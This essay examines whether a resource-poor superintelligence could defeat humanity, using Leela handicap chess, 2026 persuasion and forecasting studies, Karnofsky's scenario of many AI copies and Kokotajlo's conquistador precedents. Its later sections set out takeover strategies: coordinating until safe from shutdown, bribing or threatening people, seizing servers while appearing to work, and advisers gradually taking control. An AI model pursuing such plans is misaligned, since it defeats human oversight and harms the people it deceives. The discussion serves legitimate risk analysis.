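A physically possible plan can still fail because the other side has more money, people and weapons. Erik Hoel, the neuroscientist who doubts that any mind could be good at everything, uses this point in another argument, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. He imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on. If it played you at chess with only its king and pawns, he says, you would beat it easily even if you rarely play. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, he thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players beat it consistently.

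Hoel then describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation without dying. In StarCraft terms, the AI would start with one worker on a map that human bases already cover. He argues that no strategy wins such a game consistently, and that an intelligent AI would know this and not try.

He is clearly right that any player will lose with a big enough handicap. But he doesn't say how big it has to be, and he assumes that an AI would start alone and with almost nothing. People have since measured the size of the handicap in chess.

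### Chess without a rook

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that learned by playing itself, as AlphaZero did. Since about 2024, volunteers have developed versions that start the game with pieces missing, and anyone can play them on the website Lichess. The project estimates that starting without a knight is a handicap of about 3, without a rook about 4, and without the queen about 8, on a scale where starting without one particular pawn is 1.

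Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which Leela started without one of its rooks. Its opponents each had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move, and played for prize money. Leela moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

Chess ratings put this result on a scale. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

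1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent, which corresponds to a d of 155. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so without a rook it did as well as someone rated 2321 would do with all the pieces. Players who reach 2300 can earn the title of FIDE Master, two ranks below grandmaster.

In fast games, Leela can beat the best players in the world without one of its rooks. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a 14-game match with this handicap by 9.5 to 4.5. To test a larger handicap, the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 games, with Leela starting without its queen and the human without the queenside knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters played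 more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, came out ahead.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent's time | Opponents | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 71% |
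| Two knights | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players (5 games) | 50% |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Felix Xie, international master | 56% |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 41% |

People do far better when they have time to think. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2909 in fast games against top grandmasters and at 2321 in the slow games, nearly 600 points lower. The project estimates that in slow games an international master rated about 2400 would score 50% against Leela without a rook, so a top grandmaster with an hour and a half would probably win. If conflict outside chess is similar, an AI that could force people to respond within minutes would need far fewer resources than one that had to let them think for a week.

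Leela's handicap versions overcome these disadvantages by playing for the mistakes that people make, even though this makes their play less safe. A normal chess program assumes perfect replies, so it has little basis for choosing a move when it is a rook down, because every move loses. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in these games the best moves matter much less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to make its position even worse to get winning chances. In Jerusalem, it complicated the game until its opponent overlooked something. Nobody beat it there with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as judged by another chess program.

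Skill at ordinary chess was not enough to make up for a missing knight against grandmasters. Komodo Dragon, like Leela, was far stronger than any human on equal terms, but it won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 at this handicap. *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives this as the best earlier result for a program playing grandmasters in formal matches without a knight. The opponents and conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but much of Leela's success seems to come from training for the handicap itself.

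Most of these figures come from the project's own reports, and many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings. Even so, Hoel's threshold is far from where most people would have put it. His king-and-pawns example still holds, but by the project's account, a person must be nearly as strong as an international master to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen, and most chess players would lose.

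### What the chessboard leaves out

Strategy can probably make up for a lack of resources more in chess than in a real conflict. Leela's handicap versions had played over a million games by December 2025, and losing had no consequences for them. An AI could not rehearse a war against humanity in the same way, and one failed attempt might lead people to shut it down. Leela's opponents also play alone, while in a real conflict many people could examine the same situation, use computers to check their ideas, and call for reinforcements.

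In another way, chess may understate the weaker side's chances, because players have almost no way to add material. A player who starts without a rook can gain new pieces only by getting a pawn to the far end of the board. Outside chess, an agent that starts with very little can earn money, rent computers, make copies of itself and find allies.

StarCraft is closer to the real world because its resources grow. A 30-second head start matters there because early workers gather the resources to build more workers, so the lead compounds. But compounding helps whichever side grows faster. If an AI starts with a millionth of everyone else's resources, and theirs stay the same, it catches up after about 20 doublings. That gives people about 20 years to notice if the AI's resources double every year, but less than two years if they double every month.

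An AI might not be able to keep doubling for that long, because it would need customers, suppliers and somewhere to run, and people could refuse all three. Hoel's conclusion therefore depends on how fast an AI could grow, but in his essay he considers only how little it would have at the start. One of his readers suggested that it might not start with so little. People might hand over most decisions to AI because it made better decisions, and then find that they were the side with far fewer resources.

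### Whether people are already near the limit

Leela can give up a rook and still beat people only because they play chess much worse than it is possible to play. If people were already close to the best possible performance at most tasks, a superintelligence would have little extra skill to make up for having fewer resources.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

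In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan says most tasks aren't like chess. People are bad at chess because they can't calculate enough, but a computer can. Medical researchers are held back by missing knowledge, which faster calculation alone doesn't supply. Writing has an intrinsic limit, presumably because an essay can be only so clear or moving, however clever its author.

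Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple software. They also expected that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both skills would matter a great deal to an AI with few resources, since it would have to time its actions well and get people to help it.

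*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, lists both predictions among those that events have falsified or soon will falsify. Much of the relevant evidence is from 2026.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. In the first three, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

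Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, did best among the humans, at 8.3 points. They had helped choose the proposals, had spent about eight hours of paid time researching them, and could win £1,000. AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people in the first two experiments, and none was higher than the AI average.

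In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI won largely because it could write faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had returned for extra coaching (an estimated difference of 0.0 points). The number of factual claims in a conversation also fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups the researchers compared, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The limits changed several things at once, so the drop in claims can't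 be proven to have made AI less persuasive, but both results suggest that it did.

False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell which speakers were making things up.

Giving many reasons is a known method of persuasion, and the AI used it better than the debaters did. The researchers had instructed it to provide information, a strategy that earlier work had found effective. The debaters learned to imitate it in two four-hour sessions, during which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their own old conversations. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. Go players could adopt a program's new moves after seeing them, but the debaters couldn't type fast enough to do what the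 AI did, even though they could see how it was beating them.

This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. At the same length and speed, AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared person, as you would expect if there is a limit on how persuasive a short message can be. But outside an experiment, an AI opponent has no reason to write as slowly as a person.

The experiments don't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, either. Agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice, and someone who gives away part of a £1 bonus probably wants to help. Neither is much like betraying an employer or unlocking a laboratory for a stranger. The debaters also couldn't copy and paste prepared text. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them, and nobody in these experiments had that help.

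The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a follow-up to the donation experiment after about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An AI that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, or get them to do something irreversible while they still agreed with it.

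### AI against skilled forecasters

AI forecasting improved faster than people who measure it had expected. In February, Metaculus (2026), a platform where people estimate the chances of future events, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

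One win doesn't show that AI is better. If the ten strongest entrants were equally skilled and five were AI systems, an AI would win half the time. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. It also reports a more careful comparison that is less flattering to AI, in which the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. On this evidence, AI has caught up with good forecasters but hasn't pulled far ahead of them, as it has in chess.

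A typical AI forecaster is a general language model inside a program that guides its research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one for the chance that colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a 7 per cent chance, because halving them would require several unlikely developments, including vaccines against more than 200 viruses and widespread use of a treatment for a mild illness.

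"Tetlock Among the Machines" argues that AI still has worse judgement than people, but makes up for it by doing in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A careful person would reason in the same way as the AI, but more slowly, and people often fall back on judgement because they don't have time to look everything up.

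A model's developers can give it only the information available before a past event, such as an election, ask for a forecast, then change its instructions and ask again. Human forecasters can't repeat a forecast this way because they can't forget the outcome.

Most of these questions are about what will happen if the forecaster does nothing, but a strategist needs to know what will happen under each possible action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought they were still worse than the best people. These questions are also harder to practise, because only one action is taken and nobody finds out how the others would have gone.

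Forecasting can still bring in resources. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting exchange Kalshi, equivalent to doubling the money about every two weeks. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and record returns always partly reflect luck. The rival company FutureSearch made 6 per cent on $100,000 over about three months. Large bets also move the price against the person making them, so nobody could keep doubling their money that fast for long.

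### Winning by numbers

These gains in persuasion and forecasting came mostly from doing familiar things faster and more thoroughly. That may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

He starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year. The world has about 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would amount to a workforce 6 per cent as large, but unusually skilled and able to work without sleep.

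Karnofsky took these figures from a forecast that could be off by large factors. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million. He points out that the forecast's central estimates would give more copies, because they assume a larger training run. He also expects the number to grow after the first year, as the copies earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, one for every 30,000 of the 300 million copies in his example.

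Karnofsky argues that AI systems would cooperate until they had somewhere safe to run, so that humans couldn't stop them by turning off the computers. They might pay or threaten people to rent property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work. He compares them to a population that avoids hopeless uprisings and waits for a chance to win. Every step of the plan he describes is a known strategy, and governments have faced bribery, fraud and revolution for thousands of years.

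If he is right, Hoel's image of a lone worker on a crowded map is wrong, because the AI side would start with millions of workers that people themselves had made. Leela's results would also matter less, since the AI side would have little handicap to overcome.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that the copies work together. Karnofsky supposes that AI systems everywhere want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, and he leaves the reasons for later essays. If some of them stayed loyal, people would have millions of skilled workers too. He replies that a balance of power between companies or countries doesn't help if all their AI systems take the same side. That is true, but the argument then depends mostly on whether they would. Copies of one system might well share a goal, but they would also share weaknesses, so people who caught one plotting would know what to look for in the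 rest.

A workforce without bodies also depends on people to run power stations and build chips. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly into this kind of work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after the first central power station, because factories first had to change their whole layout. A similar delay would give people more time to notice trouble. But Karnofsky's argument would still apply if AI spread slowly, as long as people kept adopting it because it was profitable, which Narayanan and Kapoor also expect.

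### Cortés and his allies

Small forces have sometimes defeated larger ones without overwhelmingly better technology. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three such cases to argue that a small AI could take over much of the world with somewhat better technology and strategy than its opponents. He says he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

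In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and a few cannons to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and for a time ruled the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. After a revolt drove the Spaniards out, Cortés returned with a larger army and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, arranged a meeting with its emperor and seized him there. In the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had taken ports that controlled much of the region's trade.

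Kokotajlo thinks guns and steel explain only part of the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons and gone home. The Spaniards also had experience from taking the Canary Islands before they reached Mexico, and Pizarro presumably copied Cortés. The emperors they captured had never dealt with anything like them.

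Many historians would object to the words "small force". By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army or less. Most of the allies came from peoples who resented Aztec rule, and they might have described the war as their own victory with some foreign help. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall attributes the conquest mainly to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons. He also shows that capturing the local ruler was standard Spanish practice rather than one commander's innovation.

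Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed people on every side of the war, but most Spaniards had survived it as children. The Inca empire had just been through an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised these points, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might happen only "in times of chaos & disruption". He later read three long histories and withdrew the qualification.

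Kokotajlo's best reply is Afonso's conquests, because neither plague nor civil war explains them. But Afonso also had ships and support from home, and his conquest was the least complete because he took only ports. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures to set against these successes, but there were some. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived.

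The objection about allies changes what the cases show, but it doesn't make them reassuring. Cortés removed the difference in numbers by persuading other people to fight for him, rather than overcoming it by fighting better. Afterwards the Spaniards broke their treaties with those people and ruled them too. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover could likewise begin as a war between humans, with AI advisers on one side gradually taking control of it.

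An AI would have some of the same advantages. It could talk to millions of people at once, and many governments, companies and individuals have rivals they would like to beat. But it would also face people who have read about Cortés, unlike the Aztecs' enemies. Those enemies had their own reasons to help him, and his plan depended on their agreement. When the survivors of the revolt reached the city of Tlaxcala in 1520, they had lost many of their men and most of the country was hostile to them. The Tlaxcalans could have killed them but decided to take them in.
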